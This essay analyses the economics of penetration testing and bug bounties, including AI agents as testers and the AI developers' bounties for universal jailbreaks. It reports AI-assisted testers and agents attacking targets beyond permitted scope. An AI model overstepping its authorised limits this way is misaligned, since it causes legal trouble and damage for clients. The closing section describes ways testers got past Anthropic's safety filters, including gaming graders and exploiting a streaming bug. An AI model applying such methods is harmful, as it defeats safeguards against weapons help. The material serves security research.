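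Later bounties cost more than the first. The Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022) tells other parts of the department to expect costs of $250,000 to $800,000 per bounty, depending partly on complexity and scope. By then the service, which runs the programme, had organised more than 40 bounties. The upper end of that range is close to Carter's estimate for a contractor, though some later targets, such as internal networks and hardware, were harder to test than a public website.

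The service also says bounties find critical flaws that traditional penetration tests can miss, because the hackers have more varied backgrounds and tools and earn more for severe flaws. Its document gives no counts to support this. The reasons are plausible, but the service was promoting bounties to potential customers.

### Thirty reviewers of one small program

A fairer way to judge hired testers is to give several of them the same target and compare their results. In a study described in *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation on software vulnerabilities, 30 hired reviewers read the code of a small content management system, a program for running a website. The code had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types.

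No reviewer found all seven flaws. Most did poorly, and the results varied widely. Neither experience nor education predicted who would do well, so a client couldn't have picked the best reviewers from their CVs. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A company that hires only people who rarely raise false alarms may therefore end up with reviewers who find fewer real flaws.

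The reviewers were developers rather than specialist testers, and one small program is a narrow sample. But the program was short enough that a reviewer who missed a flaw had probably looked at the faulty lines and not recognised the problem.

The number of reviewers a client needs depends mainly on the flaws that few people recognise. If half of all reviewers would spot a flaw, a team of four has a 94% chance of catching it. If only one in ten would spot it, the client needs 22 reviewers for a 90% chance. These figures assume that reviewers work independently and don't tend to miss the same flaws, so a team with similar training would need to be larger.

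### Ten penetration testers on one network

Lin and colleagues gave ten professional testers a much larger target, a research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester had the same starting equipment and a student-level account, with four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. The researchers told them to work as they normally would and to prioritize severe flaws.

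The ten hired professionals each found between 3 and 13 valid flaws, with an average of 6.9. All of them found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access, so a client who hired only one of them would still have learned of a serious problem.

But the client would have missed far more. The ten lists contain 69 valid findings of 49 distinct flaws, so 20 findings were repeats. Twelve of the repeats came from two flaws. Eight testers found that anyone could take control of certain Windows machines through a remote-access device, and six got into a server's management controller. The other 47 flaws had only eight repeats among them, so at least 39 were each found by only one tester. One of these was a critical flaw in a university web application that exposed users' login details.

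These counts are enough to estimate how many testers the university would have needed. Suppose that 39 flaws had one finder, eight had two, and the two common ones had six and eight. A group of five testers drawn at random from the ten would have a 50% chance of including the only finder of a given flaw, and a 78% chance of including at least one of two finders. Adding up these chances for all the flaws gives the number that a group of five would be expected to find, and the same method works for other group sizes.

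| Testers hired | Distinct flaws expected | Share of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 26% |
| 5 | 27.7 | 57% |
| 8 | 41.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 49 | 100% |

The tenth tester would still add about four new flaws, so ten testers were not enough to find all the flaws in the network. The Chao2 estimator, which uses the numbers of flaws found by one tester and by two, gives a total of 49 + 39²/(2 × 8), or about 144. Any other way of spreading the eight repeats over the 47 flaws gives a higher total. The ten testers together had probably found at most about a third of the flaws.

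Part of the reason is the size of the network. A hundred hours spread over 8,000 machines comes to 45 seconds per machine, so the testers had to choose where to look, and they chose differently. In a normal engagement of a week or two, each would have found more, and their lists would probably have overlapped more. One tester noticed a directory server that seemed worth investigating but never went back to it, though others reported a flaw there. More time might have prevented that kind of miss, but it would have helped the reviewers of the small program less, because they didn't recognise what they were reading.

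The counts also depend on how the researchers separated flaws. One of the two testers with 13 findings got credit for three critical flaws because three models of the same management controller were running outdated software, which another client might have counted as one flaw. The other tester with 13 had done much of the scouting before the study's equipment was ready. The range from 3 to 13 is therefore only a rough measure of skill.

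Even so, a much smaller share of the professionals' reports were invalid or duplicates. Of their 71 reports, 69 were valid, and 49 (69%) were both valid and not duplicates, compared with 12% for the Pentagon's crowd. The professionals earned a flat fee, so they had no reason to submit a doubtful report in the hope of a reward.

The professionals' fees came to $20,000, or about $410 per distinct flaw, which is less than half of what the Pentagon paid per flaw. This excludes the time that researchers and university staff spent checking reports, and the university network may have had more easy flaws than the Pentagon's websites. Still, the result suggests that hired testers don't always cost several times as much as a crowd.

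### AI agents and testers who use them

The same study tested AI agents. ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built, uses one language model as a supervisor that sends other models to investigate targets in parallel. The researchers ran two versions, and each made 11 submissions in its first ten hours. Nine were valid from the stronger version, which cost $59 an hour, and six from the cheaper one, which cost $18 an hour.

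The stronger version came second overall under scoring that rewarded technical difficulty as well as severity. It came third by number of valid flaws, behind the two testers who had found 13. It used models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable, so the ranking is less useful now than the evidence on what the agents and humans each missed.

ARTEMIS missed the flaw in the remote-access device that eight of the ten humans had found, because it struggled with a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that none of the humans had broken into. They gave up when modern browsers could not connect to the server, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line. At least four of the stronger version's nine flaws have no obvious match on the human lists, including one in the network's name servers and one involving file servers that hosted malware.

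When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that humans had found and it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main problem was noticing weaknesses rather than exploiting ones it knew about. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that some hacking challenges that were hard for human teams were easy for AI agents, and vice versa.

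Running an agent again helps in the same way as hiring a second tester. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), pooling the results of three runs nearly doubled one agent's recall, the share of the target's vulnerabilities it found. A client who pays for one run may therefore get about half of the vulnerabilities that three runs would find.

Most contractors will now use AI themselves. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 testers by experience and gave each person eight hours on an identical copy of a network. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. The testers with AI made more valid findings and reached more machines, but a tester without it got the highest score.

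However, testers with AI attacked far more targets outside the permitted scope, which could cause legal trouble or damage in a real engagement. They also tended to follow similar attack paths, since they all had the same model. If five contractors use the same model, each may find more than before, but together they may find less variety than a client would expect from five people. The trial doesn't show how much variety is lost when testers choose their own models, as they normally would.

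The same AI agent working alone never got into a machine on the internal network, so the human testers contributed something. This is weak evidence about the strongest models, since the researchers chose this one partly because it didn't often refuse security work.

### Methods that find different flaws

Hired testers also differ in how they search. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four techniques to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code:

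- In systematic manual testing, a person writes test cases from a list of security requirements and then works through them.
- In exploratory manual testing, a person follows experience and hunches.
- Dynamic tools attack the running program automatically.
- Static tools scan the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

The static tools found the most vulnerabilities, while exploratory testing found more severe ones. Each technique found flaws that the other three had missed. The manual techniques found at least as many flaws per hour as the automated ones, whereas automated tools had been faster in an earlier study of smaller medical systems.

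This was a case study of one program, and some of the data came from students' coursework, so the rates per hour may not apply to professionals. The finding that each technique adds something is better supported, because the earlier study found the same on other medical systems.

A contractor that doesn't receive the source code can't run static analysis tools on it, however skilled its staff are. A second firm hired on the same terms would bring new people but have the same limitation, so the client might find more flaws by giving the first firm the code.

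Two people who use the same technique can still look for different things. Security practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) distinguished between checking for known vulnerabilities and hunting for new ones. Two competent testers should get similar results when they check for known ones, for example by running a scanner on standard software or looking for common configuration mistakes. Hunting depends more on personal history, and some interviewees said they looked for flaws they had exploited before or mistakes they used to make as programmers.

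A client who asks for a penetration test may want assurance that its system has no well-known vulnerabilities, or may want to learn what a determined attacker could discover. One careful contractor may be enough for the first aim. The second requires people with different backgrounds, which the Defense Digital Service sees as the advantage of a crowd.

Hunting is also expensive, so it makes sense to save it for targets where cheaper methods have failed. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues recommend that novices first search widely and prepare targets for automated analysis, and that experienced hackers then use the novices' notes to examine selected targets in depth.

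### What a contract can buy

A contract can require a tester to examine every item on a list and record the ones that passed. A bounty doesn't require this, so if no hacker reports a flaw in a login page, the owner can't tell whether 50 people tested it or none did. But hiring a professional doesn't guarantee coverage, which comes from the instructions in the contract. Lin and colleagues' testers were professionals on a flat fee, but they could choose their own targets on a huge network, so their findings were as scattered as a crowd's might have been.

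The clearest advantage of hired professionals over an open crowd is access. The Pentagon's first bounty covered only public websites, while the department and its suppliers had tens of thousands of sensitive systems that outsiders couldn't see, according to Federal News Network. Officials wanted to extend the bounty model to some of these. Federal News Network reported that for the next stage, the department offered a company $350,000, more than twice the cost of the first bounty, to provide a private group of "skilled and trusted researchers". The group would spend three weeks on half a million lines of sensitive code and one application on a military intranet. To use a crowd on sensitive systems, the department had to select its members much as it would select contractors.

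A contract also helps with confidentiality, since the client knows who the testers are and can restrict what they keep or publish. In the first bounty, hackers had to pass a basic background check, but Wiswell told The Christian Science Monitor that her team knew them only by their usernames. That was acceptable for public websites, but it would be harder to accept for unreleased software or for the AI models without safeguards that developers sometimes let expert contractors test.

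A single engagement still misses flaws. On the university's network, a second tester would have found almost six more on average, nearly as many as the first had found. The findings also depend on one team's habits and the access the client gave it, and the product keeps changing after the contractor leaves in a week or two.

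## Software bounties: rewards, crowd size and AI-assisted reports

A client who hires a contractor agrees on a price and a team in advance, whereas a company that opens a bounty sets only the reward and the entry rules, without choosing who takes part. The platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd host bounties for hundreds of companies, and their records give some idea of what happens when rewards and crowds differ. The records cover flaws in software and company systems, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, but not the behaviour of AI models.

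### What a typical programme pays and receives

Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* uses data collected in December 2018 and January 2019 on 212 HackerOne and 99 Bugcrowd programmes. The average HackerOne programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, for an expected 156 valid reports. That is about $540 per report, the same as the Pentagon's hackers earned per flaw. Walshe and Simpson put the first-year cost of a London software engineer at about $65,000, so the average programme cost more than one engineer but less than two.

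Few programmes are close to this average. *Hacking for good*, by Sridhar and Ng, analysed HackerOne's own records from 2014 to 2020, including those of private programmes. The data covered more than 50,000 valid reports from about 3,800 monthly observations of programmes. That is about 13 reports a month per programme, which agrees with Walshe and Simpson's 156 a year. But the median programme received only four a month, and the median bounty was $367. A programme with both medians would receive 48 reports a year and pay about $18,000 for them. A few very large programmes raise the averages. The internet company Oath, for example, spent almost $1 million a year and had received more than 5,000 reports.

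Walshe and Simpson also estimate that an average programme will learn of 13 critical flaws a year. They base this on the 3,000 most recent public reports, 8.5% of which were critical. The estimate may be too high. At the sample's average payout for each severity level, a year's 156 reports would cost about $236,000, nearly three times what programmes spent. Either companies publish their more serious reports, in which case 13 is too high, or the companies that publish reports pay more than others.

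As with the browser bounties, the annual cost excludes staff time, and nobody measured how many flaws an additional engineer would have found. Sridhar and Ng point out that it also excludes platform subscriptions.

### The rush when a programme opens

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that a hunter who stays with one HackerOne programme is less and less likely to find another flaw, and that rewards don't rise fast enough to compensate. Suppose each further flaw is half as likely to be found as the last but pays 50% more. The expected payment then falls by a quarter each time (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), and after five flaws it is 24% of the original amount. Hunters therefore have good reason to move to a newly opened programme, where the easy flaws haven't yet been found.

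The figures for new programmes fit this. Postmates, a delivery company, paid $26,124 for 75 flaws in its first week on HackerOne, when an average programme could expect three valid reports a week. OpenAI's security bounty turned up 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). Walshe and Simpson attribute such spikes to automated tests for common problems such as cross-site scripting.

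A company can run most of those tests itself before it opens a bounty. The number of flaws found in the first week depends on how many of those tests the company skipped, so it is a poor measure of what a crowd adds to staff and contractors. The Pentagon's bounty lasted less than four weeks, so much of its total may have come from a similar early rush.

The two platform studies found different trends in reports after a programme's launch. Walshe and Simpson plotted six programmes and found that reports arrived at a fairly steady rate. Sridhar and Ng found a decline. In their preferred model, which compares each programme with itself over time, the number of valid reports a month falls by about one for every eight months a programme has been open, which is steep for a programme that gets four a month. Their sample is far larger, so a decline is probably the more common pattern. But they had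 no data on scope, the range of products that hunters may attack. A company that keeps adding products or releasing new code also keeps adding flaws, which could explain why some large programmes hold steady.

### How much a larger crowd adds

Maillart and colleagues also found that a programme with twice as many hunters would receive more than twice as many valid reports. This is hard to explain by search alone, because each new hunter on a fixed target can add only the flaws that everyone else missed. The total should therefore level off, as it began to do with the ten penetration testers on the university network. A likelier explanation is that large, popular products contain more flaws and also attract more hunters.

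Differences in skill may also contribute. When HackerOne had more than 200,000 registered hackers, the top 100 had submitted 40,690 of its almost 72,000 reported vulnerabilities (57%), and the top five had submitted almost 10%. A larger crowd is more likely to include one of the top 100. If hackers picked programmes at random, the chance would be 5% for a crowd of 100 and 39% for a crowd of 1,000.

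Walshe and Simpson found that the ten highest-ranked hackers on Bugcrowd had contributed to an average of 118 programmes each. So two companies that each open a bounty to the crowd may be getting many of their best reports from the same few people, with the same habits and blind spots.

A comparison of public and private programmes also suggests that a larger crowd mainly adds invalid reports. Anyone on the platform can submit to a public programme, while a private one requires an invitation. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hackers and receive about ten times as many invalid reports. But in a version of their analysis that adjusts for pay, age and industry, the two kinds differ by only about one valid report a month. The paper's text and its table of results label the variable differently, so it is unclear which kind receives more.

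Hunters also differ in what they want. Hata, Guo and Babar, in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, matched names across the public credits of 82 programmes in 2015 and identified 2,504 individuals. About 60% had earned only one bounty. The most active 20% earned 64% of all bounties, and occasional contributors earned the rest, more than a third.

The researchers found two types of active hunters. Most moved between many programmes, while a smaller group concentrated on Chrome, Firefox and sometimes GitHub, the site where developers store and share code. The researchers then surveyed seven people. The four who moved around were mainly interested in the money and mostly spent less than six hours on a flaw. The three specialists typically spent days, and one left a computer searching for weeks. All three said they wanted to make the products safer and liked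 the organisations behind them.

Seven people are too few to support the details, but the difference in working habits would matter to a company choosing between a crowd and a contractor. A hunter who spends half a day on each product repeats a familiar set of checks, much as a contractor on a short engagement might. A specialist who knows one product well is more like an unpaid insider. Browser makers seem to have attracted such specialists partly because their products are open source and widely used. A company with a little-known product may pay the same bounties and attract only hunters who test it briefly.

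### What higher rewards buy

Sridhar and Ng estimate that the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in valid reports when bounties rise by 1%, is 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. At that elasticity, raising bounties by 10% would bring only 1 to 2% more valid reports.

Their model relates the number of valid reports in a month to the logarithm of the average bounty, with a coefficient of about 0.78. Doubling the bounty is therefore associated with about half an extra report a month (0.78 × ln 2). A company that pays the median $367 each for four reports spends about $1,470 a month. If it pays $734 each for four and a half reports, it spends about $3,300. The extra half report costs about $1,830, or roughly $3,700 per additional report, because the company also pays double for the four it would have received anyway.

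How far to trust this result depends on whether the analysis separates cause from effect. A flood of reports can slow a company's repairs, and a simple analysis would then make slow repairs appear to attract reports. Sridhar and Ng therefore use an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause but has no other link to the outcome. For repair time, they use the programme's repair time three months earlier, since this month's reports can't have affected it. They also test whether new programmes take reports away from existing ones. Because companies may join HackerOne when it is doing well, they first predict the number of new programmes from the number of publicly reported data breaches in the previous nine months, which might frighten companies into joining. They then test whether this predicted number affects reports to existing programmes.

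Sridhar and Ng had no instrumental variable for bounty size, so their elasticity shows only an association, although comparing each programme with itself removes constant differences between companies. They think the estimate is probably too low because they couldn't adjust for severity. Severe flaws are rarer and earn larger bounties, so a month with a few severe flaws has a high average bounty but a low count. Companies may also raise rewards because reports have fallen, which would hide some of the effect. But if a company raises rewards when it launches a product, the effect would look too large.

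Other evidence also suggests that hunters respond only weakly to the size of the reward. In Walshe and Simpson's data, a programme's average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in how many reports it received. Almost 10% of the public reports in their sample earned no money. Some hunters want experience, or the reputation that leads to invitations to private programmes. But an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues found that better-paying programmes received more reports, and that monetary rewards attracted more hackers than a mention in a hall of fame.

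The effect of higher rewards may depend on the hunter. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care little about bounty size, while the best hackers care more because they have other options. One of the platform's top researchers said he was attracted by Google's practice of paying established hackers a retainer as well as bounties. If the managers are right, higher rewards would mostly change who looks and how hard they look, and a count of valid reports would miss much of the benefit. Nobody has tested this directly, and one of the two authors worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to companies that may worry they can't afford them.

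The estimate for new programmes is much less certain. Maillart and colleagues had found that new programmes reduced reports to older ones. Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that competition for hunters is harmless. Their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.22 reports a month for each new programme to a gain of 0.09. If ten programmes opened in a month, an existing one that receives four reports a month might lose about two of them or none.

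### Duplicates and invalid reports

Usually only the first person to report a flaw earns the bounty, so anyone else who finds it before the company fixes it goes unpaid. The median programme in Sridhar and Ng's data took 52 days to resolve a report, which leaves plenty of time for others to find the same flaw. Faster repairs would protect users and save hunters' time, and they would cost the company less than raising rewards would if its engineers have time to spare.

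Bounty hunters can profit from submitting reports that are probably invalid. Suppose a bounty is $500 and the time a hunter spends writing a report is worth $50. On average, the hunter profits from submitting any report with more than a 10% chance of being accepted. If one report in ten is valid and each costs the company $25 to check, the company spends $250 in staff time per valid flaw, which is tolerable. The company would like the hunter to check the finding first, but the hunter gains little by doing so.

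Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) modelled several ways to discourage invalid reports in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. A platform can bar hunters whose share of valid reports falls below a threshold, or limit how many reports each may submit. Both rules give hunters a reason to check their work, but the first can shut out beginners who would have improved, and the second also holds back the most productive hunters. The researchers propose rewarding hunters for validating their reports, which lets each one choose how much checking is worth the effort. The result is theoretical and assumes that hunters can tell a good report from a bad one if they try.

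Companies seem to have kept up with reports before AI tools became common. HackerOne's standard gave them five days to respond to a report and ten to triage it. Walshe and Simpson found that the average company met this standard 97% of the time, but five companies met it less than 20% of the time.

### Prevention and salaried work

Some critics object that bounties spend money on finding individual flaws when it could be spent on preventing them. A company might pay for reports of the same kind of mistake every month without changing how its programmers work. Bounties might also draw skilled people away from jobs building safer products. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, has argued that bugs are symptoms of larger flaws in a company's processes, and that only large companies have the resources to diagnose those flaws. On that view, a small company that opens a bounty pays to learn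 about individual bugs but doesn't find out what causes them.

Sridhar and Ng tried to test Moussouris's argument. If large companies learned more from each report, they should receive fewer reports over time. Companies at the 75th percentile of revenue instead received slightly more than those at the 25th, by about 0.05 reports a month. Sridhar and Ng take this as a lack of support for her argument. The test is weak because large companies also have more code to attack and the data didn't include scope, so a large company could learn more from each report and still receive more of them.

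There is better evidence against the worry that bounties draw people away from salaried jobs. Walshe's doctoral thesis at Oxford, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, concludes that taking part in bounties is not viable for significant numbers of hackers, even in the short term. Most hunters work part-time, and more than a quarter are full-time students, so few of them can be giving up a salary. But the few who find most of the flaws could earn a living from bounties, and they are the people a security team would most like to hire.

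The objection about money is stronger for a company with no security staff. If it spends as much on a bounty as an engineer would cost, it gets a list of problems but has nobody to fix them. Once it has an engineer, the bounty reports can help them decide which kinds of flaw to prevent. If 20 of a company's 48 reports in a year are about cross-site scripting, an engineer can change the tool that builds its web pages so that it neutralises hostile input everywhere. A fall in such reports would then suggest that the change worked.

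### Machine-written reports and real AI discoveries

Language models lower the cost of writing a report relative to the cost of checking it. In the example above, if a model cuts the cost of writing a report from $50 to $1, a hunter can expect to profit from submitting any report with more than a 0.2% chance of earning $500. At that threshold, the company would spend $12,500 checking 500 reports for each valid one. Most reports would have better odds, but hunters would have no financial reason to withhold those near the threshold.

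*The End of the curl Bug-Bounty* (2026), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes a similar experience at the curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. Since 2019 the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or a little over $1,150 each, close to Google's early average for Chrome. More than 15% of reports were real until the end of 2024, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. The small team then had to read more than 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from fewer than seven, and many were long, plausible, model-written texts. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026, hoping that people would stop sending poorly researched reports if there was no money in it. The project continued to accept reports without payment.

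Curl's decision to stop paying bounties makes sense if Sridhar and Ng are right that money has little effect on the supply of valid reports. A project that stops paying would then keep most of its serious contributors and lose the people who were sending guesses. But Sridhar and Ng's estimate may not apply to ending payment altogether, because it comes from companies that all paid something. A change from $500 to nothing may affect people differently from a change from $500 to $400.

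Companies with more money have restricted entry instead. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub now has separate public and private programmes. A private programme restores some of the deterrent against bad reports, because a hunter who sends too many can lose the invitation. It also makes the crowd smaller and gives newcomers fewer ways to prove themselves.

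AI also finds many real flaws, and maintainers may struggle to fix them all. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), reported on a review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may be recent, minor or mistaken, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without updating the ledger. Even so, paying for more discoveries would do little for these projects until they have more people or better tools to fix the flaws they already know about.

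When finding flaws was slow, a company could reasonably judge a bounty by the number of valid reports it received per dollar. That measure is less useful if repair is now the bottleneck, because one report with a reliable demonstration and a tested fix may be worth more than ten that only describe a problem, whoever sends it.

### OpenAI's security bounty and the Hacktron break-in

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000. Reports of unsafe model behaviour went through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in 2026, now takes some of those reports. The security bounty still covers OpenAI's websites, accounts, code and the connections between them.

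OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* announced changes to the bounty in March 2025, and ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* puts the new maximum reward at $100,000. Hunters can infer little about their likely earnings from the maximum, as a case in September 2026 showed. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

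Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* reports that the hackers chained two flaws together to reach employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They proved they had access by using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to submit a proposed change to the code. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude and received a $6,500 bounty.

The attackers used AI as a tool, and the flaws were in the systems around OpenAI's products. The attack didn't involve making a model give a forbidden answer, and the same team could have used Claude against a bank. The case matters to an AI developer because those systems protect valuable assets, including the code it uses to build its products.

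After paying for Claude, the team had at least $3,500 left for three people's work. Lin and colleagues paid the professionals they hired about $200 an hour, and at that rate $3,500 buys less than 18 hours. If the three researchers spent more than six hours each, they probably earned less than a penetration tester would have. They also risked finding nothing. Publicity may have mattered more to a small firm than the bounty, and hunters with that motive would be insensitive to price. But a criminal or a foreign government with the same $3,000 to spend on a model might have valued that access far more than OpenAI did.

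OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The main terms are now:

- Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex earn a base reward of up to $30,000.
- Exceptional critical flaws still earn up to $100,000, the same ceiling as before, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.
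- Well-documented reports earn a multiple of the base reward.
- Hunters who keep contributing rise through five loyalty tiers with larger bonuses.
- Short campaigns offer extra money for testing newly launched features.

OpenAI also promised to top up bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. News outlets had reported Hacktron's bounty by September 18, more than six weeks before the announcement, so it fell outside that window.

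On Sridhar and Ng's estimated elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, paying four times as much would bring roughly 15 to 30% more valid reports. That alone would be a poor bargain, but the new terms are aimed at quality rather than volume. The estimate also comes from programmes with a median bounty of $367, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled team would do for $30,000. The bonus for good documentation addresses triage as well, since OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate and fix a bug. The loyalty tiers should help keep specialists, who are scarce on Hata and colleagues' evidence. The campaigns direct hunters to new code, where flaws are likely to be easiest to find, before attackers get there.

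Besides running the bounty, OpenAI has its own engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes, in a project called the Defense Factory. Hunters may therefore report more flaws that the engineers already know about, which would help neither side. This is more likely if both use similar models.

### Anthropic's dispute with Cathedral

A bounty's rules also give outsiders permission to attack, but the outsiders and the company can disagree about how far that permission goes. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The intruders had seen some customers' contact and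 account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the bounty's rules, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

Companies and bounty hunters both have reasonable interests in how far a test goes. Customers haven't agreed to let strangers read their details, and a company can't easily tell a researcher from a thief during an intrusion. Many bounties therefore tell hunters to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. But companies also pay more for flaws with serious consequences, and the surest way to demonstrate the consequences is to keep going. As in Yu and colleagues' trial, AI agents make this limit harder to enforce because they can go far beyond it before anyone checks what they are doing.

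Strict enforcement can also discourage researchers from reporting flaws. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 top researchers, which Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because they feared legal trouble from a company with no disclosure policy. A policy that leaves unclear whether it covers suppliers' software could have the same effect. Attackers won't limit themselves to the company's own software, and according to Cathedral, third-party software was the way in.

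OpenAI responded by hiring both teams. On November 2, it announced that Cathedral's researchers would work with its staff, using OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. On November 6, it announced a separate collaboration with Hacktron to examine the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). A contract can set the limits of testing in advance, which avoids the kind of argument Anthropic had with Cathedral.

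These arrangements also suggest that open testing can help developers find good contractors, a benefit that the cost per flaw leaves out. CVs poorly predicted the 30 code reviewers' results, so a developer may learn more from seeing who has already broken into a well-defended company. For $6,500, OpenAI got a report of two flaws and unusually convincing evidence of the skill behind it.

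## Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for universal jailbreaks

The flaws Hacktron reported were in the systems around OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders to attack the models themselves. Their main prizes are for a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Both companies use questions about biological weapons or similar threats.

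Anthropic and OpenAI care most about universal jailbreaks because someone building such a weapon would need help with many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) assumes, for illustration, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the attacker needs detailed answers for all ten steps of a process, they succeed 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This overstates the protection, since real attackers can try again or fill gaps from other sources. A universal jailbreak is still clearly worse than one leaked answer because it works on every question.

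### Two tests of Anthropic's filters

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, uses a language model to generate examples of each, and trains the filters on the examples. The output filter checks each answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied for the first large test, choosing them mostly by having a language model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. They included academics, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the filters at least three times. Each tester had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten questions.

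To grade testers' answers, Anthropic listed the details that recurred in answers from a model without safeguards. A tester's answer passed if its score against this list was at least half the unprotected model's average.

The testers sent 113 reports, of which 85 were usable. No report passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, and more than 30 passed on the easiest. Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the filters. Some testers reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the listed details.

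One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software bug that let the model keep writing briefly after the filter flagged the answer, so Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the filters. The distinction wouldn't have mattered to an attacker, and Anthropic has since said it treats such infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, gives the results. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team used a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because the entrant had to feed in parts of one answer and adapt the jailbreak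 for some other questions. The remaining two used several jailbreaks each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

| | Invited testers | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on several kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
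| Feedback | Which answers passed, then one retry | Automatic grading of each submission |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on questions answered | $10,000 for the first to clear all levels, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

### Did the public test better?

The public found a universal jailbreak and the invited testers didn't, but the two groups attacked different systems. The invited testers faced filters that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues describe a later version for chemical weapons that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The public demo's filters were probably closer to this version, which would have let more prompts through. But Anthropic had also improved the training, so the later filters weren't necessarily easier to beat.

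The questions differed too. Since some questions were several times harder than others in the first test, swapping a few could change the result.

Feedback may have mattered most. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the demo's winners needed at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question. In the first test, a tester got two rounds per report, so 40 rounds would have taken 20 reports. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have no such feedback and could check an answer only by trying to follow it.

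The prizes gave people different reasons to continue. An invited tester could earn something for a partial success. Demo participants had no cash prize until the third day, when Anthropic announced one for clearing every level.

Even the numbers of people aren't comparable, because the 339 are only those who passed the demo's first question.

Chance alone could also explain the result. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The probability that a test lasting T hours finds none is e^(−T/3,700). For 3,000 hours, that is

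e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44.

So a group exactly as good as the public would have found nothing about 44% of the time.

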